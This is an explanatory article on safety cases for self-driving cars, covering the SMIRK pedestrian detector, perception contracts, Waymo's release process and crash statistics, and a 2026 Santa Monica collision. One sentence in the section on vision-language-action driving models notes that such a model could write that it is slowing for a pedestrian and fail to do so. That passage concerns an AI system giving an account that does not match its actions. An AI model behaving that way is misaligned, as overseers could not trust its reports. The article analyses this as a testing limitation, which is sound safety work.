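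Developers object that regulators will turn assessment into a list of fixed tests, which will soon be out of date. For example, UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, so it does not cover someone running at 10 km/h. Manufacturers can also design cars specifically to pass a fixed test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. UL chose a flexible standard partly because the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it.

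This is a good reason not to rely on fixed tests, but a weak reason to reject independent assessment. An outside assessor can apply UL 4600 without any prescribed tests, and can ask about cases that no test includes, such as runners and umbrellas. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, told Mobility Engineering that a safety case was about building trust rather than getting "some stamp". Trust is easier to build if the person who approves the safety case doesn't work for the company.

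Without fixed tests there is no pass mark, and a developer with more engineers and data than the assessor can usually produce another argument. A few compulsory tests give the assessor grounds for refusal that the developer can't dispute. China's combination of a dossier review with confirmatory tests is therefore sensible, provided that someone keeps adding scenarios and manufacturers don't know all of them in advance. The motoring federation FIA takes a similar view of the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, which calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

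Independent assessment would also ease the conflict over secrecy. Tesla's Cybercab file may contain legitimate trade secrets, but an assessor bound to confidentiality could read it. The public would still not see the evidence, but would know that someone other than Tesla had found it good enough.

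## A safety case for one learned component: the SMIRK pedestrian detector

Carmakers seldom publish the evidence behind their safety cases, so outsiders can rarely check them. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022; journal version 2023), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released a complete safety case for the learned detector in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. They also released the program, the test reports and 185 GB of images. SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, on synthetic images, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

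Even this project could not be fully open, because its industrial partners worried about liability. The team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and acknowledges that this weakens the study.

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages. Engineers define the component's role, write its safety requirements, and then assure its data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces one part of the argument, and engineers return to an earlier stage if one fails. AMLAS assumes that someone has already identified the hazards of the whole vehicle. York's companion guidance, SACE, covers that wider task, but Borg and colleagues used the process in ISO 21448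 for it.

### One pedestrian on an empty road

When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, it calculates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to the learned detector, a neural network called YOLOv5 with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

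The operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. These limits exclude the low sun described in the previous section and anyone lying in the road, as the woman in San Francisco was. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items, from requirements to test results.

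The team identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent that. SMIRK therefore has a much stricter limit on false detections than on misses.

### Where the numerical limits come from

Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector to show how to derive a limit. Engineers decide how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver, and then divide by the number of signs it passes in that distance. If the car may miss one sign in 1,000 miles and passes 500, it may miss one in 500. The camera records each sign many times, so the engineers then work out in how many of those images the detector must find the sign for the car to stop in time. In the example, it must find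 the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres.

The engineers then have to turn these limits into a training target for the model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score that combines misses, false detections and position errors, and set a minimum of 0.90. Because a good result on one can offset a bad result on another, the engineers have to show in the safety case that any model that reaches 0.90 also meets the original limits.

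SMIRK's limits have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues adapted them from earlier research and took one, a detection rate of 93%, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They then tested whether it suited SMIRK. A limit chosen this way gives a developer something to test against, but it doesn't show how many collisions would occur if the detector barely met it.

### Training on three simulated people

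The simulator had eight human figures. The team sent each one across or along the road in 616 ways, varying its speed, direction and distance, and recorded ten images a second. It also recorded spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road, to represent objects the car should not brake for.

Borg and colleagues divided the images by pedestrian figure, because images of the same figure on the same road would be nearly identical, and a model could pass a test by memorizing them. The development data contained two men and one woman. The developers' own tests used a second man and woman of similar appearance, and the final verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

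This makes the final test more demanding, but it also means that the training data contained no children. The full dataset is half men, three-eighths women and one-eighth children, roughly the same proportions as among victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden. AMLAS requires evidence that data are balanced and complete, but the evidence here describes the full dataset rather than the training data.

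The simulator also provides few examples of objects other than pedestrians, because nothing appears on the road unless someone puts it there. Only about 2% of the development images contained no pedestrian, and the only objects in those were cylinders. The cylinders proved essential for teaching the model to tell people from simple shapes, but the images without pedestrians included none of the other objects found on a real country road, such as signposts, bin bags and scarecrows.

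After training, the developers chose a score threshold of 0.448, which gave 0.1 false detections per 100 images on a held-back part of the development data. The same threshold gave 0.21, about twice the rate, on the verification data, which came from the same simulator but used different people and objects.

### What the independent testers found

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model tested it on the verification data. The table gives the limits as stated in the requirements. The last column is for the complete component, in which the second network can cancel a detection.

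| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8. It took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image, against a limit of 100.

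The detection rates are lower than they should be because the testers divided by all the images, including those with no pedestrian to detect. When an image contained a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector alone found the pedestrian 99.9% of the time and the complete component 98% of the time.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but this holds only because the published results use a 3% limit on failed five-image sequences instead of the 1% limit in the written requirement. Under the written limits, neither version passes all four tests, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the complete component fails too many sequences. Readers can find this discrepancy because the whole safety case is public.

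The team then tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction. The 25 scenarios covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting her. In the other, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second, although it had about a second to brake. SMIRK also passed the same scenarios with small random changes, and it never braked for a shape.

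The detector worked correctly in both collisions, so they do not count against it. They show why AMLAS ends with a deployment stage, since a car can still hit people even when its detector meets its own requirements.

### Five misses in a row

A 7% limit on misses sounds lax for a safety system. A developer might reply that the camera takes ten images a second, so the car will soon get another chance to detect the pedestrian. If misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000.

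But consecutive images are nearly the same. In a tenth of a second, a pedestrian walks about 15 centimetres. Her clothes and the background are the same, so whatever caused the detector to miss her in one image is probably still there in the next. Suppose that after one miss, the chance of missing her again is 80%. The average miss rate can still be 7%, but the chance of five misses in a row is now 0.07 × 0.8⁴, or 2.9%, which is about 17,000 times higher than if the misses were independent. In the extreme case, the detector always misses the same 7% of pedestrians and never misses anyone else, so the average miss rate and the chance of five misses in a row are both 7%.

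SMIRK's results show this clustering. The detector alone missed pedestrians in 0.14% of images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 0.13%, about 70 times higher.

The requirement on five-image sequences is therefore the most useful of the four, because it measures some of the clustering directly. But it treats a sequence with two misses the same as one with five, and it covers only half a second of an approach that lasts several seconds. The 95% limit for stop signs has a similar weakness if testers pool the images of all signs. A detector could then pass while missing one sign in 20 completely.

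Testers would get better evidence by counting encounters instead of images. For each encounter, they would record whether the system detected the pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to stop, and the length of the longest run of misses. The encounters would also have to vary in clothing, background, light and anything else that affects detection. SMIRK's verification data contain over 150,000 images of pedestrians within 80 metres, but these come from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures, so they provide little evidence about how well the system would detect others.

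The tests of the complete braking system were scored by encounter, but only 50 encounters involved pedestrians, including the randomised ones. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters, 50 successes would show only, with 95% confidence, that SMIRK brakes promptly in at least 94% of cases.

### A monitor that rejected the road worker

A runtime monitor separately checks a model in operation and triggers a fallback when the model's inputs or outputs look unreliable. SMIRK's second network is a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the developers used to train and test the model. It is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them. Because it learned from the development data, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared error between the original and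 rebuilt images is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

The monitor rejected all the simple shapes, as the team wanted. False detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23. The remaining 23 were pedestrians whom the detector had found but outlined badly, so braking for one on a collision course would have been right.

The monitor also cancelled 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of them, likely because of his work clothes, since the figures in the development data wore casual or business dress. Each figure supplied about a third of the images, so the complete component missed the road worker in roughly 9% of his images within 50 metres. This is over the 7% limit, even though the average across all figures was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK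 meets its limits for them, but with the monitor on, SMIRK misses the road worker more often than it misses children at close range.

A person in high-visibility clothing at the roadside is well inside the operational design domain, but the monitor may still reject the detection because the image is unfamiliar. Loosening the threshold would accept more correct detections of road workers, but also more cones mistaken for pedestrians.

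Other weaknesses come from how SMIRK uses the monitor. The monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel a detection but cannot correct a miss. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. One bad image can therefore cause a continuous run of misses, even though the independence argument relies on SMIRK getting a second chance. The monitor was also so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

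A monitor's input limits what it can detect. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone changed too little of the image to stand out. The final version receives only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. A car that needed warnings about both poor visibility and unfamiliar objects would probably need two monitors.

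A monitor that checks for unfamiliar images will miss some errors. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that a model fails to learn, even though the training data cover it, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The monitor would not flag this sign, because it looks familiar. Comparing sensors could help. If the radar tracks something on a collision course and the camera's detector finds nothing, at least one of them is wrong or the object is not a pedestrian. SMIRK does nothing in that situation, because its designers assumed that the car would have other systems for animals and obstacles.

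Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment how the system will respond to each alert and how they will investigate its cause. SMIRK can respond to an unfamiliar object by doing nothing, since a driver is watching the road. In a driverless car, slowing down would usually be safer.

### Perception contracts

Monitors are meant to detect perception errors. Another approach is to assume that perception will always be somewhat wrong and work out how much error the car can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) take this approach in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, using perception contracts, which other researchers had already applied to lane keeping and drone landing.

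A perception contract gives, for every true situation, a range of readings that the perception system might produce. It has to meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real readings always fall inside the range, in all the weather and lighting the contract covers. Correctness means that the controller keeps the car safe whichever reading in the range it receives. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary mathematics, because it involves only the controller and the physics of the car.

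Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

- Distance before braking starts: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.
- Braking distance: 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.
- Total: 43.3 m.

With perfect perception, the car can wait to brake until the obstacle is 43.3 metres away. If the contract allows perception to overstate the distance by up to 10%, an obstacle at 43.3 metres could be read as 47.7 metres away, so the car has to start braking at a reading of 47.7 metres. If that reading is exact, the car stops 4.3 metres earlier than necessary.

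The contract also has to cover missing readings. At ten images a second, the car travels 2 metres between readings, which raises the threshold to 49.9 metres unless the half-second delay already allows for it. If the detector can miss the obstacle five times in a row, the car may travel 12 metres between readings, so it has to start braking at (43.3 + 12) × 1.1, or about 61 metres. A developer who assumed that misses were independent would leave out the distance added by consecutive misses.

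The proof applies only if the detector never overstates the distance by more than 10%. Whether it stays within that limit depends on the learned model, and researchers can check this only by comparing its readings with the true distances in many examples. They still have to test perception, but the contract gives them a specific limit to test against, so they no longer have to decide whether a detector is "good enough".

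The true distance is unknown on the road, so Miao and colleagues apply the contract in reverse. They work out which true situations could have produced each reading, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. In the example, a reading of 44 metres could mean that the obstacle is only 40 metres away, so the car should already be braking.

Miao and colleagues tested this correction on simulated cruise control in different weather and road conditions, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%, and lengthened those journeys by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to violations of conformance, meaning that the true situation was sometimes outside the range of possible situations that another neural network had learned from data. A method that fails in 12 of 45 known dangerous scenarios needs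 another layer of protection.

### When one network does everything

SMIRK's requirements and perception contracts both need an output that testers can compare with the truth, such as a box around a pedestrian or a distance in metres. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into driving commands, often with a written explanation. If one network does all of this, testers may have no separate detection to check.

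The explanation is not a substitute, because a model could write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and fail to slow, or brake correctly without mentioning the pedestrian.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) have begun to adapt safety cases to such models. They worked with SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using only a camera. Their main concern is that a passenger may tell the car to do something dangerous, such as reverse when someone is behind it, a hazard that SMIRK doesn't have. They offer two reusable outlines for an argument, one claiming that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it carries out safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. Both outlines divide the claim into situations such as crossing an intersection, changing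 lanes and overtaking.

Whether "reverse" is a dangerous instruction depends on what is behind the car. A claim about instructions therefore depends on a claim about perception, which the two outlines don't show how to support. The safety case for SimLingo includes a claim that the model processes camera information properly, but Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work.

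AMLAS doesn't fill the gap either, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not for generative models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that generative models are a poor fit for traditional safety cases because developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it.

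Testers can still put a pedestrian in front of the car and record whether it stops. This measures the result that matters and includes the effect of clustered misses, but a successful stop doesn't reveal why the car braked. A car that brakes because of the pedestrian's shadow will pass the test at noon and may fail under cloud. Testers could trace most of SMIRK's cancelled detections to one figure. To find such a pattern in a single network, they would have to repeat whole drives with different pedestrians, which takes far longer than running a detector on stored images.

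A developer could also add a separate detector that can brake on its own, and assure it as Borg and colleagues did. This would restore an output that testers can check. The developer would have to decide which system has priority, as Uber and Volvo did only after the Tempe crash. They would also have to test whether the two systems miss the same people, which is likely if both learned from similar images.

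## Waymo's safety case and crash statistics

The SMIRK team published its whole safety case, but that case covers a single detector in a simulator. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, must argue that an entire fleet is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver. It has published the method behind its argument and a large amount of crash data, but not the test results that justify each software release.

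### No unreasonable risk

Waymo's top-level claim is that its service poses no unreasonable risk, rather than no risk, because no driving is free of risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

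For behavioural hazards, Waymo sorts its evidence along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be;
- whether the car or another road user started the conflict;
- whether the skill under test is obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun;
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state;
- whether the evidence concerns single events or overall rates.

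This helps the company find gaps in its evidence. It might have excellent evidence of how its cars respond when someone else runs a red light, for example, but little on how often its own cars surprise other drivers. Avoiding conflicts is also a different skill from avoiding collisions. A car avoids a conflict by slowing down beside a row of stopped vehicles, and avoids a collision by braking for a child who has already run out.

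Favarò and her co-authors, who work for Waymo, call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper".

### Twelve criteria and a release decision

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release, which is a particular combination of software and hardware for a particular use. Some concern the company's processes, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and dealt with known security weaknesses. Others concern the car's predicted driving, including its collision rate, its compliance with road rules, its behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it stops where it shouldn't. Such stops matter because a stranded car can cause a crash, although moving can be worse, as it was in Cruise's crash.

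The evidence comes from testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, the three kinds named in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests of conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car turning across the robotaxi's path. Engineers compare the system's result with that of a computer model of a human driver. A scenario counts in the system's favour if the system avoids a crash or reduces the injury risk where the model would not, and against it if the reverse is true. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score.

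A good group score can hide a serious defect, such as poor results whenever a child runs out between vehicles. SMIRK's average miss rate hid its poor results with the road worker in the same way. Separate criteria for vulnerable road users and for situations with a high potential for injury should help reviewers notice such a defect.

Waymo predicts the collision rate by combining real collisions with simulated ones. For example, if a test driver takes over because a cyclist has swerved, engineers can simulate what the car would have done without the driver. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist reacts. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In these reconstructions, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The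 first result is less impressive than it sounds, because if a driver caused a crash by running a red light, a system that stops for red lights removes the cause.

For each Waymo release decision, the owner of each method reports on the candidate, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No single criterion takes priority, though a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number, so the final judgement is partly qualitative. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, likewise found that none relied on a single universal criterion for deciding when testing was sufficient.

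The Safety Board also decides how to introduce a release. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or cap the mileage in each city. If the board thinks a release could cause at most one serious injury per five million miles, a cap of one million miles limits the expected number of serious injuries to 0.2 while staff check the prediction against real driving.

The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, although other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. Outsiders therefore know that Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver near pedestrians, but don't know the passing score or the current release's score.

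### What the outside auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They found that the programme satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments, and a best-practice document from AVSC, an industry consortium.

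An auditor can confirm all of this without deciding whether a particular car is safe. For example, the auditor might check that the criterion for pedestrians has an owner, a target and an up-to-date report, without checking whether the target is strict enough. The announcement does not mention any independent repeat of Waymo's tests or any approval of a software release.

TÜV SÜD also spent several days observing the remote assistance workers, who give a car information in unusual situations but do not drive it. It had earlier reviewed Waymo's programme for police and fire crews. When Waymo (2024) announced that review, it said it had spent years helping to shape industry best practices. Auditors who apply such practices are therefore partly checking Waymo against advice it helped to write. This is sensible if Waymo knows the subject best, but it makes the check less independent.

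Waymo published the auditors' conclusions in a blog post. The driverless-truck company Gatik went further when it commissioned an audit of its own safety case, promising to make the findings public, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024). Even published audits would be hard to compare, because systematic ways of evaluating these safety cases "remain underdeveloped", according to Wagner's *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026).

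### How many miles without a death?

A company could try to avoid these arguments by driving until the statistics settle the matter. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

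*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule of three to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million)). A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

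Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |

Even a fleet with half the human death rate would often fail the first test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

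By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. Waymo nevertheless makes no claim about deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate would also be a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's cars drive mostly on city streets.

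Less severe outcomes are more common, so data on them accumulate faster. In Waymo's cities, human drivers are involved in 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Waymo could show a lower rate by driving only about 14 million miles without such a crash.

The same calculation shows that a perfect record in a new city is weak evidence of safety. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars drove in Atlanta, while its cars had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. By the end of June, the expected number of crashes had risen to about 1.9 and the chance of having none had fallen to 15%, still too high to rule out luck.

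### The record at 271 million miles

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's online data hub applies the same basic method to the mileage since then. The counts below come from the hub's rounded percentages and differences. The 95% intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the human rate as exact.

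| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |

The advantage varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 with pedestrians, while Waymo had 15 and 7. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, where Waymo had 88, 48% below the expected 169. The hub counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include crashes in which a human driver ran into a robotaxi as well as those in which a robotaxi ran into someone else. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, but that difference was not statistically significant.

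San Francisco strongly influences the overall result. It accounts for 30% of the miles but over half of the expected injury crashes, because its human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The benchmark for human drivers starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road the robotaxis use, excluding freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles,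 so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look much safer.

Under-reporting creates a bias in the other direction. Waymo has to report even minor contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate, which means dividing the reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

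Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Its own count of serious injuries could be incomplete because it depends on police reports, and Waymo marks the severity as unknown if it can't obtain one in time. There are only three known cases, so two more would reduce Waymo's advantage from 95% to 91%.

The mix of roads a fleet drives on matters because crash rates vary within a city. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that did 80% of its driving downtown at the same local rates would average 3.4 and look about twice as dangerous. Waymo corrects for this by weighting the human rate in each small area by the miles its cars drove there. It can't do the same for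 time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it does not represent a good driver. Waymo replies that these people are part of the traffic its cars replace, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. Insurance claims provide a partial check. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which suggests that newer cars explain little of the difference.

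Another objection is that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

None of these problems seems large enough to eliminate the difference. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval for serious injuries, the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate. The data support the claim that the fleet has had a far lower rate of injury crashes than the average human driver on the same kinds of street. They are weaker evidence about rare situations, deaths, or how the next software release will drive.

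### Old miles and new software

Waymo adds up miles driven by many versions of its software, but safe miles from one version may not predict how another behaves. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, discusses a series of incidents in which robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. He argues that if the behaviour was new, the safe miles driven by earlier software did not predict it, and if it was old, Waymo's validation had missed it. Illegal passes that hurt nobody would not appear in the injury statistics.

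A reader of Koopman's article replied that a system that is worse in rare cases may still be worth using if it greatly reduces deaths and injuries overall. But a company can pursue that reduction while keeping its cars from operating around school buses until it has fixed the defect.

Waymo gives three answers to the problem that its software changes over the period its crash data cover. First, most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly. Second, researchers commonly combine different versions of a technology when they study its effect on crashes, as they did for automatic emergency braking. Third, the safety case, not the crash data, is meant for approving new releases.

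Waymo's airbag crash rate appears to have fallen, which the overall average doesn't show. An example on the hub gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The latest total implies about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Better software may explain part of the fall, but Waymo also expanded into new cities and has revised its data and methods over time.

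A long record of safe releases is evidence that the approval process works, but it can't show that the latest release has no new defect. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. At that pace, a new release would need up to three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it has fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and well over a year without a death to show the same for fatalities. Until then, confidence in the release depends mainly on Waymo's internal tests, whose targets and results are not public.

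### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped someone off in front of the school. It turned left and was traveling at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The car braked but hit her with its front right corner, causing minor injuries.

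In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both speeds are right, the impact with a human driver would have had more than five times the energy. NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

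Waymo doesn't name the model in its post, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), one of the benchmarks in its collision avoidance tests. NIEON represents a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver in the crash statistics.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model called ReD, or Reference Driver, which it describes as a careful and competent human. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people constantly predict what will happen and act to avoid surprise. The model also includes how people notice that an object is approaching because its image grows, and how they gather evidence before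 reacting. The preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), reports tests in three scenarios.

Peer review of a driver model does not validate every calculation made with it. The Santa Monica result depends on when the girl became visible, how soon the simulated driver reacted and how hard it braked, and Waymo's post gives none of these. A small change in the assumed reaction time would change the result substantially. If the simulated driver and the robotaxi both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the simulated driver would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 mph by starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds later.

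### Attentive or careful?

Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in "this same situation", which presumably means driving at 17 mph beside the queue. Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off earlier or taken another route. On this view, Waymo's model estimates how well a person would have braked, but not whether they would have needed to brake so hard.

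By Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15.9 mph or less instead of 17 mph, assuming it started braking at the same place and just as hard. At constant deceleration, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. This result holds whatever the braking rate was, although the speeds are rounded and the girl would have been in a slightly different position.

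The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. By this calculation, the car would not have touched her at 15 mph. If it obeyed the school zone limit, it must have been accelerating past the queue about a second before it braked.

Waymo compares much better with a human driving at the legal limit of 25 mph, who would have hit the girl at about 23 mph if they began braking where Waymo's simulated human did. Many parents may prefer a robotaxi to that driver. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner, of a local street-safety group, who considers distracted and speeding humans the greater threat and would welcome more Waymos. Union leaders, who also object to robotaxis as a threat to drivers' jobs, called for Waymo's permit to be suspended.

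In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA says it is investigating whether the Waymo car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day, the nearby school and the other children there. It also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. NHTSA and Waymo say the girl it struck came from behind a stopped or double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video from the car and a school camera, says the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would help show how much warning the car had.

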